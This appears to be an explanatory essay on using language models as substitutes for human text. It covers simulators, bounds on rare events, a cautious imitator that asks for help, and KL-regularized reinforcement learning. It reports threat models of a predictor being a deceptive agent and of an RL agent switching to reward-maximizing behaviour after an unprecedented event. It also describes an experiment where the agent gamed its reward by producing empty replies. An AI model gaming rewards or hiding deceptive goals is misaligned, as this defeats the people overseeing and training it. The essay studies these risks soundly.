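Janus writes in *Simulators* that GPT does not seem to pursue goals of its own overall, but that a prompt can make it act out a character that does. Scott Alexander's review, *janus simulators*, retells a story about a user who got a poor answer to a question, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a good one. The model was continuing a text about the question both times, but the second text called for a clever character. Janus adds that GPT is a simulator only "insofar as it is inner-aligned", meaning that training has produced a system that actually aims at prediction.

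*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Hubinger and colleagues, examines how to get useful work from a predictor by choosing what to condition it on. It warns that asking for more means conditioning on something less likely, which adds risk. The humans whose output the model predicts may be unsafe, or the supposed predictor may be a deceptive agent.

Unlikely conditions also weaken the guarantee from total variation distance. If a share c of human texts meets the condition, the distance between the two conditional distributions can be as large as v/c, up to the maximum of 1. A model that is 0.01 from human text overall could therefore be wrong about every text that follows a prompt found in one of every hundred human texts.

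The argument has limits even for a perfect imitator. Human text includes fraud and fictional villains' speeches, so a prompt can elicit either. Ortega and colleagues also showed that a model that copies an expert's choices without access to the expert's information can act badly even when its samples look exactly right as text.

### What the bound on unprecedented events allows

The imitation argument matters most for events that people never or almost never cause. The earlier bound allows an event absent from human text to occur in up to 9.5 per cent of samples when the total KL divergence is 0.1 nats, and in up to 86 per cent when it is 2 nats.

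These figures are upper bounds. A model would reach one only if all of its error fell on a single event and it were perfect in every other respect. Real models spread their errors over punctuation, names, topics and much else, and any particular harmful act may get almost none of the misplaced probability. Log loss is not enough to check this, because it measures overall error and not how that error is distributed.

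Sampling can confirm that a model's text matches human text only for events that are not too rare. If 3,000 independent samples contain no instance of an event, its rate is below about one in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million samples, drawn using the prompts people will use.

### A learner that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves a safety guarantee for a different kind of imitator. This learner takes over from a human demonstrator in a world that never resets, so a mistake may be permanent.

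1. It ranks its candidate models of the demonstrator by their probability, given what the demonstrator has done so far, and keeps the leading ones.
2. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any leading model gives.
3. If the leading models disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose one leading model gives three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and another gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The learner takes the first action with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.3. It never takes the third on its own, and it asks for help the remaining 20 per cent of the time.

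If the true demonstrator is among the leading models, the learner's own probability for an action never exceeds the demonstrator's. When the learner asks for help, the demonstrator chooses the action. An action's total probability is therefore at most 1 + θ times its probability under the demonstrator, where θ is the chance that the learner asks at that step. This bound limits the reverse divergence, whereas log loss controls only the forward one. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that asking becomes rare, and that events unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the learner.

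In a simulation with about half a million candidate models, the learner recommended restaurants to fussy clients, who would leave if its choices stopped suiting them. It asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left in 20 runs.

The proof assumes that one candidate model matches the demonstrator exactly, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda consider unrealistic in many settings. The designer must also set the cut-off for leading models well below the prior probability of the true one, without knowing that probability. The result about unlikely events requires the world and the demonstrator to react to an action the same way regardless of who chose it. The method needs a demonstrator who stays available indefinitely, and computing it exactly is intractable for rich classes of models.

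The guarantee is also numerically weak. With the simulation's settings and equal prior probabilities, the bound drops below 1 only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is less than about e^(−6×10¹⁹). The learner did far better in the simulation than the theorem guarantees. Ordinary language models have no such guarantee, because they generate every token without querying a demonstrator.

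### Optimising a model that stays close to an imitator

Developers often train a base model further with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. To keep the model from changing too much, they penalise its KL divergence from the base model. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue that this penalty may not keep the model's behaviour close to human behaviour.

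Let p, q and r be the distributions over actions for people, the base model and the model after reinforcement learning. Pre-training makes KL(p‖q) small and the KL penalty in reinforcement learning keeps KL(r‖q) small, but neither limits KL(r‖p). Suppose people never take a certain action, while both models take it once in 1,000 times and otherwise choose actions in the same proportions as people. Then KL(p‖q) is 0.001 nats and KL(r‖q) is zero, but KL(r‖p) is infinite. Reinforcement learning can make the action common. Raising its probability from one in 1,000 to certainty increases KL(r‖q) to only 6.9 nats.

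Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives shorter ones more weight. One explanation is that people behave normally until some unprecedented event and then do whatever maximises the reward. Data from before the event can't rule this out. If the extra clause adds 20 bits to the description of normal behaviour, this explanation keeps at least about a millionth of the weight of the normal one. A reward-maximiser could then switch to that behaviour after the event with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 14 nats, however long the behaviour continued. More training data leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, but this reduces the problem extremely slowly.

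One experiment tested part of this idea with Mixtral-8x7B, a base model. One copy wrote a student's side of a conversation, while an agent trained from the same model wrote the teacher's side and earned reward when the student's replies were positive. With a budget of 20 nats for a 256-token conversation, the agent learned to write nothing. The student then replied with nothing, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward.

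Most of the divergence came from the first few empty replies. After those, the base model gave further empty replies a high probability, so they added little divergence. In longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence, empty replies were at least as common, even though the average divergence per token was lower. GPT-3.5-turbo, used as a judge, rated the base model's conversations as better 89 per cent of the time.

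The experiment showed that a limit on divergence that looks small per token can still allow a lasting change in behaviour. The resulting failure, silence, was harmless, and the experiment did not show that the best way to earn reward is generally simple, which the theory requires. Cohen and colleagues propose measuring divergence from the cautious imitator that asks for help, rather than from the base model, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical approximation of that imitator.

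### Which uses survive drift

Short continuations are the best substitutes for human text, especially when a person or a human document supplies each new prefix, because the model's errors then have little chance to accumulate. One example is a simulated customer who writes a single turn in a real conversation. Kang and colleagues also had a base model write several candidate turns and an instruction-tuned model choose among them. This kept the MAUVE scores near those of base models, and the divergence over three conversational moves fell to 0.28. Choosing among N candidates multiplies the frequency of a rare fault by at most N, so a small N limits the damage if the selector favours that fault.

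Samples can also be used for comparisons if researchers check them against human data. Suppose samples overstate the share of polite replies by five percentage points under each of two survey wordings. The estimated difference between the wordings is then correct, although both estimated shares are wrong. Researchers can't assume that the errors are equal, so they need some human replies to both wordings.

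Samples can be used to estimate how often a common property occurs in human text if the total variation distance between the two distributions is small. If the distance is 0.05 and 40 per cent of samples have the property, between 35 and 45 per cent of human texts have it. If only 0.1 per cent of samples have a property, the same distance allows any human rate from zero to 5.1 per cent. Samples are therefore a poor guide to the frequency of rare events, and truncation makes them worse by removing unlikely tokens.

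Long unsupervised samples are the least reliable substitute for human text. A model that passes every test on single paragraphs may still become incoherent after ten pages, so anyone who wants to use its ten-page samples in place of human writing has to compare them with human texts of that length.
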